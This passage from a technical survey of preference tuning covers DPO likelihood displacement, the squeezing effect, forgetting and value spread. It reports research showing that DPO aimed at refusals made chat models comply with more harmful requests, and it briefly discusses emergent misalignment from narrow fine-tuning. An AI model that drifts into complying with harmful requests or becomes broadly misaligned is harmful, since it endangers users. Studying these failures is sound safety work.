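| Both fall | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.41 | −1.79 | 0.22 |
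| Both nearly vanish | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.989 | −3.40 | −6.40 | 0.05 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although B has fallen from 30 per cent to 1 per cent. Nearly all the probability has moved to C, which appears in none of the comparisons.

*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as one constraint on two unknown probabilities, so both can rise or both can fall at the optimum. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They add that DPO's updates shrink towards zero once the gap between the two responses is wide. If the preferred response has lost probability by then, the loss does little to restore it.

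Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show how much this freedom permits. Suppose the RLHF penalty covered only the responses in the data set, so that moving probability to any other response cost nothing. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest reward among those other responses, and let $\rho(y)$ again be the ratio of tuned to reference probability. At the optimum, shifting a little probability between a compared response $y$ and the best uncompared one must leave the objective unchanged:

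$$r(y) - \beta\,(\log \rho(y) + 1) = r_{\max}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - r_{\max}}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

For two compared responses, the difference in $\log \rho$ is the difference in reward divided by β, as it is under the full penalty, so the DPO loss is the same for both problems. But if some uncompared response is at least as good as $y$, then $\rho(y)$ is at most $1/e$, and $y$ loses at least 63 per cent of its probability. The proof shows that the loss allows this solution, but whether training moves towards it depends on the network and the data.

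Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, give an example from a trained model. The prompt asked how long a printer would take to print 200 pages. Both responses gave the right answer, and their rewards were 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred response from −14.3 to −121.5 and the log-probability of the other from −43.4 to −443.2. The gap between them widened from 29 to 322 nats, as intended, but the preferred response became more than $10^{46}$ times less likely.

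### When "No" over "Never" produces "Yes"

By 2024 several groups had seen preferred responses lose probability, and had blamed limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the earlier supervised stage. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect and showed that it needs none of these. Each prompt in their simplest experiment contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a short supervised stage, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

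| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

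The largest fall was harmless, because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

Their explanation starts with how a model scores tokens. At each position the network computes a hidden vector $h$, and token $z$ gets the score $\langle W_z, h \rangle$, the inner product of $h$ with a vector $W_z$ that the model stores for that token. To widen the gap between the scores of the preferred token $y^+$ and the dispreferred token $y^-$, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. Every other token's score changes according to how well its vector lines up with that direction.

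Suppose the token vectors were positions on a single scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The difference from "Never" to "No" is +0.5, towards agreement. A step of +0.5 raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers the scores of "No" by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but raises "Yes" even more. If these are the only tokens, "No" loses probability whenever "Yes" starts with more than a quarter of the probability of "Never". Real training also changes the token vectors, which pushes the preferred token up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

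For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions of the preferred and dispreferred responses, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

The inner product measures how strongly lowering the probability of the dispreferred response also lowers that of the preferred one, and the squared length measures how strongly the direct push raises the preferred one. A higher CHES score means more displacement. To test this, they ranked the pairs in a preference data set by score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, the order of the subsets matched the amount of displacement exactly, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs made preferred responses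 more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their final hidden vectors predicted displacement.

The most serious result is that DPO made two chat models refuse fewer harmful requests when it was meant to make them refuse more. Razin and colleagues started with models that already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, a judge model labelled them, and DPO trained the model to prefer refusals. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates fell similarly on requests the models had not trained on. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both responses were refusals, so most pairs contrasted two similar responses, like "No" and "Never". When DPO lowered the probability of the rejected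 refusal, the probability of the preferred one fell too.

Filtering the data prevented the fall in refusal rates. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES raised refusal rates. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer. Keeping up to 15 per cent of pairs worked as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates by less than filtering did.

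### The squeezing effect

CHES identifies the pairs that cause displacement, but not the responses that gain probability. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a pattern in where the probability goes, called the squeezing effect. This effect follows from the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them.

Suppose a gradient step lowers the log-probability of a token $y$, and let the scores be free to move independently. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the step has size $k$, the scores change by

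$$\Delta z_i = k\,p_i \quad (i \neq y), \qquad \Delta z_y = -k\,(1 - p_y).$$

The score of $y$ falls and every other score rises, but in proportion to the token's current probability, so the most likely token gains most. After the softmax rescales the results, tokens whose scores rose by less than the average have lost probability. The table shows a step of size 2 on four tokens, aimed first at the least likely token and then, from the same starting point, at the most likely one:

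| Token | Before | After pushing down S | After pushing down P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.700 | 0.874 | 0.480 |
| Q | 0.200 | 0.092 | 0.373 |
| R | 0.090 | 0.033 | 0.135 |
| S | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

Pushing down S frees less than one percentage point of probability, but P gains 17 points, almost all from Q and R. Pushing down P makes every other token more likely.

The same equations give a rule for small steps. A token other than $y$ gains probability only if

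$$p_i + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The sum on the right is the chance that two independent draws match, which is 0.54 here. Only P exceeds that threshold when training lowers the probability of S, but every other token does when training lowers that of P, which starts at 0.70. Squeezing is therefore worst when the distribution is concentrated and the dispreferred token is already unlikely.

DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which can cancel the squeezing effect. If R is preferred to S after the same prefix, the terms in $p_i$ cancel. A step of size 2 then raises R's score by 2, lowers S's by 2 and changes no others, so R's probability rises from 9 to 42 per cent. As Ren and Sutherland acknowledge, squeezing dominates only once the two responses have diverged, because the upward and downward pushes then act on different prefixes. The push on the dispreferred text affects the preferred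 text through the weights they share. This form of squeezing also cannot explain Razin and colleagues' single-token runs, because both tokens followed the same prompt. Explaining those runs requires overlap between the token vectors.

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of several kinds of response to 500 prompts, including paraphrases, answers to other questions and random sentences. During DPO all of these eventually became less likely, including the preferred responses. To find where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The gain went to whatever was already most likely, which was not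 necessarily a good response. Longer supervised fine-tuning beforehand made squeezing stronger, as the rule predicts for a more concentrated starting model.

Their counterintuitive remedy was to run supervised fine-tuning on the dispreferred responses as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would no longer lower the probability of responses that were already unlikely. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47 per cent of comparisons with the standard model before DPO and 69 per cent after four epochs of DPO. With Claude 3 as judge, the figures were 47 and 60 per cent.

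### Measurements and gradient gating in 2026

Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this redistribution in *Gradient-Gated DPO* by training Pythia-410M, a small model, on conversations with human preference labels. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 nats on average and that of dispreferred responses by 26.35, while the most likely tokens gained 5.85. Preferred responses became about 150,000 times less likely, as a geometric average. Responses unrelated to the prompt fell by 27.55 nats, slightly more than the dispreferred ones.

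They propose reducing the downward push on a response once it has become unlikely. Let $s$ be the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the dispreferred response. Their method multiplies that response's log ratio in the DPO loss by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big).$$

At $s = 0.2$ the gate is 0.99 and training is almost ordinary DPO. At $s = 0.1$ it is 0.5, and at $s = 0.02$ it is 0.02, so the push nearly stops. The gate also slows the growth of the gap in the loss, which keeps the upward push on the preferred response active for longer. A second version, which sets the gate from the response's least likely tokens, gave similar results. The table compares changes in log-probability, in nats:

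| Method | Gap between responses | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Supervised stage on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO trains toward a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one, and Cal-DPO ties each response's log ratio to a target value. Both removed most of the displacement without a gate. Ren and Sutherland's remedy reduced the loss of probability for unrelated responses but did not help the preferred ones here.

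The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. On the same conversations, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it raised it by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six epochs, while many DPO recipes use only one, so displacement had longer to build up. GPT judges preferred the gated models' responses in 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons, but these covered only 30 prompts, so the narrower wins could easily be chance.

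A model can almost stop producing one exact response and still write something close to it. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, examined the tokens of individual responses after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO for one epoch. Most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the token that fell most in each response had typically lost about 10 nats. A few tokens therefore accounted for much of the change in a response's probability, which helps explain why DPO often improves responses while lowering the probability of the preferred ones.

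### Training on the model's own samples

A method is on-policy if it trains on responses from the current model, and off-policy if the responses come from elsewhere, such as another model or a much earlier checkpoint. PPO is on-policy. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs, so even responses the model generated itself become outdated as training changes it.

On-policy training should limit displacement for two reasons. First, if probability moves to a bad response, that response starts to appear among the samples, the reward model gives it a low score, and later updates make it less likely. Second, unlikely responses seldom appear among the samples, so training rarely lowers the probability of a response like S in the four-token example. It mostly lowers the probability of likely responses like P, and the softmax then spreads the freed probability more widely.

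*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an online version of DPO. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss compares the best with the worst before the model writes new ones. This requires a reward model or human judge throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding compromise, which is to generate one batch of the model's own responses in advance and mix it with existing data.

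*CroCo* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the responses' source by tuning EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own responses, then repeating the procedure with responses from another model, aya-3B. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own responses, but with aya's, its scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed the same or fell slightly. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the responses, not their quality. However, changing the source also changed the text, and the comparison measured task scores, not displacement.

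Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment shows that sampling preference pairs from the model once is not enough to keep refusals from collapsing. Drawing fresh samples throughout training might have corrected the problem, because harmful answers would have appeared more often and been rejected in favour of refusals, but they did not test this.

On-policy training does not remove the underlying mechanism either. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which trains on current samples, and describes a milder "lazy likelihood displacement" there. That evidence comes from mathematics problems, so it concerns RLVR. PPO has also reduced variety in some of the experiments described earlier. Fresh samples let training correct a bad response that has become common, but they do not stop it from concentrating probability on good ones. Ren and Sutherland did not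 track on-policy runs, because the responses change with each round. Their case that the squeezing effect is weaker in such runs therefore rests on the softmax argument and on other groups' reports of better performance.

### Changes that the preferences do not specify

These results weaken one argument for the local view. In the reward-tilted target, only differences in reward change the odds between responses. Under displacement, a response can gain probability because its vectors line up with a direction in the network, or because it was already likely. In the four-token example, the odds between P and Q rose from 3.5:1 to 9.5:1 even though nobody compared them. In the refusal experiment, the models complied more even though the labels favoured the refusal whenever only one of the two responses was a refusal. Neither change could have been predicted by applying the formula for the optimum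 to the preferences.

Displacement is weaker evidence for the global view than it may seem. Squeezing shifts probability towards responses that the reference policy already ranked highly, so it narrows the output distribution without adding new responses. The harmful answers in the refusal experiment were not new either, since the models already complied with about a fifth to a quarter of the requests. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there is often benign.

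Several variants of DPO limit these unintended changes by restoring some of what the loss leaves out:

- Guo and colleagues rewrite the DPO loss as one term that depends on the preferences and another that holds the model near the reference policy. They apply the second term to all responses, treating every response outside the data as a single item whose probability is one minus the rest. At the optimum, all uncompared responses then change by the same factor.
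- Im and colleagues penalise changes in the combined probability of the two responses, adjusted for length, so that the preferred response gains mainly at the other's expense.
- Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that is lowest when a response's probability is unchanged. If the best uncompared response has a reward β higher than a compared one, the solution in their proof keeps 57 per cent of the compared response's probability, against 14 per cent with KL.
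- Lan and colleagues shrink the downward push when the two responses have similar rewards. On the printer question, the preferred response's log-probability then rose from −14.3 to −10.4.
- *ACPO* (2026) limits the downward push in models that handle images as well as text, and keeps the preferred response's log ratio comparatively steady.

Keeping preferred responses likely does not by itself make a model better. In Im and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially won 18.8 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4. DPO raised this to 21.7 per cent, and their own variant raised it to 25.0 per cent. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses, a common remedy for displacement, reduced the win rate to 4.1 per cent, perhaps because other models had written those responses. Lowering the probability of rejected responses may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning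 in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO update and found signs that the negative half helps DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning, so a method that suppresses this half too much could lose part of DPO's benefit.

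## Whether the change stays on the prompts used in training

Developers tune a model on a fixed collection of prompts, and users then send it many others. The RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, is an average over the training prompts, so a policy that stays close to the reference policy on those prompts can move far from it on others without increasing the penalty. DPO's loss likewise covers only the prompts in its preference data. But the same weights produce the responses to every prompt, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of responses to prompts outside the training data.

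### How an update on one prompt affects another

Ren and Sutherland worked out this effect for a single small training step. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies their formula to the first token of a response, to study why models that refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones. Suppose training takes a step of size $\eta$ on prompt $x$ with target token $y$. The log-probabilities of all possible first tokens for another prompt $x'$ then change by approximately

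$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y).$$

- $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores on the training prompt. In supervised training it is large when the model gave the target token a low probability.
- $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, holds the inner products between the gradients of the scores at $x'$ and at $x$. It is large when the scores for the two prompts depend on the same weights in similar ways.
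- $A$ turns changes in scores into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities at $x'$.

The same formula applies to later tokens if the text written so far is treated as part of the prompt. The kernel changes during training, but Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable, according to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025).

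*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The change at $x'$ is then an average over responses sampled for the training prompts, each weighted by its reward minus the penalty on its own prompt. The penalty can weaken an update, but no term moves the responses to $x'$ back towards the reference policy.

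Tomihari also splits the kernel into two parts. One is the inner product of the hidden vectors the network computes for the two texts just before its output layer. The other depends on how the weights in earlier layers affect those vectors. Hidden vectors for different texts were often similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Even the least similar pairs had positive values. Tomihari proves that if no inner product is negative, the hidden-vector part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token in every context.

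Suppose this part of the kernel raises the log odds of refusing by 1 on the training prompt. If another prompt has a hidden vector of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.6, its log odds rise by 0.6. That would raise the refusal rate on the second prompt from 50 to 65 per cent, or from 1 to 1.8 per cent if the model rarely refused it before. The other part of the kernel can add to this effect or cancel it, so training can have different effects on different prompts.

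Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a similar dependence for any property of a whole response, such as safety. If a response has the property with probability $p$, the effect of a small update is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so changes spread most easily to prompts where about half of the model's responses have the property.

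Over thousands of training steps, changes to the model's outputs on other prompts add up when most examples share them and partly cancel when they differ between examples. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the formula to DPO in models that handle images as well as text. Because DPO pushes the two responses in a pair in opposite directions, the effects of features they share tend to cancel. But if the preferred responses are consistently more polite, the model is likely to become more polite on other prompts too.

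### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

Training on one set of prompts can have a small, harmless effect on others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets when it learns a new task by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty, so it was closer to RLVR than to preference tuning.

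As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL models' scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed, while the supervised models' scores fell. The drop was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a large loss on the old benchmarks.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods, using a small image classifier that they could train to convergence. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions solved the task. They measured forgetting on the clothing pictures and fitted a quadratic curve to each candidate predictor:

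| Measured change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

For the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. A supervised model trained on the correct labels that were closest in KL to the original classifier forgot less than the RL model. How much a model forgets therefore depends more on the distribution it learns than on the training algorithm. Reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it tends to find a solution close to the original model.

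They explain this with a proof that, under a pass-or-fail reward, policy gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. The proof assumes that the possible policies form a convex set, which is not true of a neural network. It also concerns reverse KL, while forward KL was the better predictor, and the two can differ sharply, as in the earlier two-response example.

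In one comparison on the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained with SimPO, a preference-tuning method. The preferred responses were correct answers from the supervised data, and the dispreferred ones were another model's wrong answers. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A simple on-policy method, which trained the model only on its own correct answers, gave results similar to GRPO's. The difference therefore came from training on the model's own samples rather than from training against bad responses. This suggests that DPO on other models' responses may not limit forgetting as reinforcement learning does.

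Benchmark accuracy also may not reflect changes that matter to users. A model could become more flattering or favour one side of every moral question without scoring lower on a coding test.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* offers a mathematical account with two modes, one for old behaviour and one for new. Let $w$ be the share of probability that the model gives to the old mode, and $\alpha$ the share it ought to keep. If the modes have no responses in common, supervised training on new data alone minimises

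$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{new}} \,\|\, q) = \log \frac{1}{1-w} + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{new}} \,\|\, q_{\mathrm{new}}),$$

where $q$ is the model's distribution and $q_{\mathrm{new}}$ its version of the new mode. The first term is 0.69 at $w = 0.5$, 0.11 at $w = 0.1$ and zero at $w = 0$, so the best solution drops the old mode entirely, however well the model had learned it. Mixing in old data prevents this: if old examples make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the training set, the optimum is $w = \lambda$.

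Reverse KL to a target that contains both modes instead includes the term

$$w \log \frac{w}{\alpha} + (1-w) \log \frac{1-w}{1-\alpha},$$

which is lowest at $w = \alpha$. With overlapping bell-curve modes, the old mode also barely shifts while the new one is learned, and the shift shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between them.

This result depends on a target that already includes the old behaviour, whereas RLHF sets no target for prompts outside the training data. The example also gives each mode its own parameters and makes both compete for the same probability. In a language model, old and new tasks usually have different prompts, so their responses do not compete directly. Forgetting comes instead from shared weights, which the example leaves out. Sampling from the current model also does not always prevent forgetting. The paper shows that TTT-Discover, a nearly on-policy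 method that favours the highest rewards, can lose the old mode if its KL penalty is too weak.

### Values that spread to new topics

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that the change spread much further beyond the training prompts when they trained models on values. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite sides of a cultural divide, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained a separate model towards each side of six such divides and kept all questions about work and family out of training. They measured which side a model chose by default, and whether it could answer from either side when told to.

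After supervised training, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on 100 per cent of new questions from topics used in training and 99 per cent of new questions about work and family. It could follow instructions to take either side on 88 per cent of questions before training, but on only 0.9 per cent afterwards. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the opposing view, so it was not simply refusing to give that answer.

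The most direct evidence on preference tuning comes from DPO. Dierking and colleagues applied it to GPT-4.1 mini without a supervised stage first, using about 220 questions per divide. The model's default shifted almost completely to the trained side at every β they tested. With β at 2, the model could still follow either side on more than 80 per cent of new questions, but with β at 0.05, a common setting, it could do so on fewer than 25 per cent. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) Both percentages are for all the new questions combined, over half of which were about work or family.

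The RLHF results are harder to interpret. On Llama-3.1, the trained side's share of default choices rose from 52 per cent at β = 0.2 to 92 per cent at β = 0.001, and the ability to follow either side declined during training at every β. However, the training compared only the two supplied answers, and its KL penalty covered only the split between them, so their combined probability was unconstrained. At β = 0.1, the tuned models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.13, compared with more than 0.9 before training. Ordinary RLHF samples full responses and penalises such a shift.

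Training only on multiple-choice questions also changed the models' free-text answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is the trained side, the supervised models' average default rose from 4.0 to 6.1. Their ability to argue the opposing side fell only from 6.3 to 5.1, so the near-total loss on multiple-choice questions overstates the loss a user would see in conversation. In the RLHF runs, the loss in free text depended on the length of training. A stronger penalty did not reduce it, and the runs at β = 0.1 ended less able to follow instructions than those at β = 0.001.

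Dierking and colleagues restored some of the lost ability by briefly training the supervised Llama models to identify which answer matched which view. The models' ability to follow either side rose above 90 per cent, while their defaults mostly stayed the same. Each configuration was run only once, and the training data pushed one value in every example, whereas real preference data mix many. The experiments therefore show how far a consistent preference can spread but don't establish how far it spreads in a typical chat model.

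### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change behaviour on seemingly unrelated topics. Researchers call the harmful form of this effect emergent misalignment and have studied it since 2025. The insecure-code example described earlier is a case caused by supervised fine-tuning. The explanation in terms of characters fits the kernel formula if many kinds of prompts depend on the same internal features of the assistant's character.

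Huang and colleagues included emergent misalignment among the settings in which they tested their theory of supervised fine-tuning. They divide the change into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's existing distribution. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

$$-p\, C_+ + (1-p)\, C_-,$$

where $p$ is the probability of an aligned response, and $C_+$ and $C_-$ are the chances that two aligned or two misaligned responses would use the same next token. If $p$ is 0.9 and $C_-$ is 0.1, the force is −0.80 when $C_+$ is 0.9 but only −0.17 when $C_+$ is 0.2. A model whose safe responses are all alike should therefore lose its safe behaviour more easily in later training.

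Their controlled experiments on safety were consistent with this prediction. In all three settings they tested, including emergent misalignment, models that had lost their alignment also relearned it faster than they had first learned it. The theory suggests that the loss of variety from preference tuning could make a model easier to change later, but the experiments used supervised training.

DPO can also cause unwanted changes on new prompts. The fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues found extended to harmful requests outside the training set. But those requests resembled the training prompts, so the change spread much less widely than in emergent misalignment.

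### Sparse updates to the weights

Preference tuning can leave most of a model's weights unchanged, but this does not necessarily limit how far the change in behaviour spreads. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares released models before and after training with PPO, GRPO, PRIME and four forms of preference tuning (DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO). Between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights were unchanged, meaning that they differed by no more than 0.00001. When DPO training was repeated on only the weights that had changed the first time, the model performed about as well as the original and ended with nearly the same weights.

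Later work found less sparsity with a different measure. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, pointed out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because bfloat16, the 16-bit format that stores most models, has larger gaps between large numbers than between small ones. They used a tolerance that scales with each weight. The two sets of results are:

| Study | Training | Weights unchanged |
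|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | DPO, Tulu 3 8B and 70B | 81%, 95% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | KTO, two models | 81%, 96% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | SimPO | 87% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | DPO on responses unlike the model's own | about 7% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | RLVR | 36–92% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.6–19% |

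Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training changes only a small share of a model's weights when the training text resembles what the model would already write. For example, supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of its weights unchanged.

Rounding accounts for much of the sparsity in weight updates. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 per cent of weights had nonzero gradients at each RLVR step, yet about 99 per cent kept the same bfloat16 value. The stored value changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004. A typical step at their learning rate moves a weight by at most about 0.000003, so more than a dozen steps in the same direction might pass before the stored value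 changes.

Two experiments confirm the role of precision. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate. They argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because RLVR runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights even with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap between the weights changed in different runs was about 0.58, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that updates from two RL models were nearly perpendicular, which is compatible with this overlap because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

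In the OLMo 2 experiment described earlier, Shiromani likewise traced the weights left unchanged by preference tuning with DPO to rounding. The sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues measured therefore comes partly from how computers store model weights.

A sparse update can also have a high rank, meaning it acts in many independent directions. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries, but changing only the 4,096 on its diagonal can give an update of full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from DPO, KTO, GRPO and PRIME had average ranks above 99 per cent of the maximum, so the changes were not confined to a few directions in each matrix.

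A tiny, low-rank update can affect almost every response. A model's output layer stores one vector for each token, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the current hidden vector. In an 8-billion-parameter model with vectors of length 4,096, changing one token's vector alters about 0.00005 per cent of the weights. If the change points along a direction that most hidden vectors share, it raises that token's score in nearly every context. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. For the same reason, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' classifier.

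### How much of this evidence concerns preference tuning

For preference tuning, there is more direct evidence that changes spread beyond the training prompts than that they stay confined to them. Dierking and colleagues' DPO runs changed a chat model's answers on topics outside the training data, and the model they started from needed no further supervised stage. The evidence that reinforcement learning preserves other abilities comes from training with rewards for correct answers, and the one preference method in that comparison caused forgetting like that from supervised training. The clearest cases of emergent misalignment come from supervised training, and most of the detailed work on rounding concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

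RLHF with PPO trains on the model's own samples, so it may limit some of the spread to other prompts, as GRPO does. But a reward for a helpful tone applies to almost every prompt, unlike a reward for correct mathematics. Developers want that tone to spread, but a bias learned from the reward model can also spread through the same shared weights. None of these experiments measured the KL divergence from the reference policy on prompts unrelated to the preference data, so the size of the spread in nats is unknown for both DPO and RLHF.

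## Tests that could tell the two views apart

A direct test of the two views requires a tuned model, the exact reference policy it started from, and the probabilities both assign to the same responses. All three are available from Olmo 3 7B's public checkpoints. In the Instruct line, comparing the supervised model with the DPO model trained from it isolates the effect of preference tuning. Using the Think line's supervised model, from which the Instruct line began, would also include the effect of a supervised stage. Measuring the effect of the RLVR stage requires a separate comparison with the DPO checkpoint.

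Tulu 3 8B is better suited to the test that also needs a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained its reward models on the preference data used for Tulu 3's DPO model, and used some of them in PPO runs that started from Tulu 3's supervised model.

A researcher could draw 64 responses from each model to each of a few hundred prompts, then record every response's log-probability under both models. The two views predict different results:

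| Test | Local view | Global view | Done for preference tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot log ratio against an independent reward | Points near a line whose slope implies a few nats | A very steep line, or wide scatter at equal reward | Only for pairs of responses |
| Compare with simple baselines at equal KL | Responses resemble those of best-of-n | Less variety, or different content | No |
| Score the reference policy's own samples | Few lose most of their probability | Many lose nearly all of it | Only on other texts |
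| Repeat on prompts unlike the training data | The change fades | The change persists | For answers, not for KL |
| Repeat with new seeds and a supervised control | Runs agree, and lose less than supervised tuning | Runs differ widely, or lose as much | In part |

### Plotting the log ratio against reward

As before, let $\rho(y)$ be the ratio of tuned to reference probability. The reward-tilted target makes its logarithm a straight line in reward, so any two responses to one prompt satisfy

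$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_1) - \log \rho(y_2)\big],$$

as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out. A researcher can therefore subtract each prompt's average reward and average log ratio, pool the prompts and fit one line, which should have a slope of $1/\beta$.

Suppose β is 0.5, so the predicted slope is 2. Here are the log ratios, relative to their average, that three imaginary tuned models give to the same four responses:

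| Response | Reward | Exact tilt | Weak tilt | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
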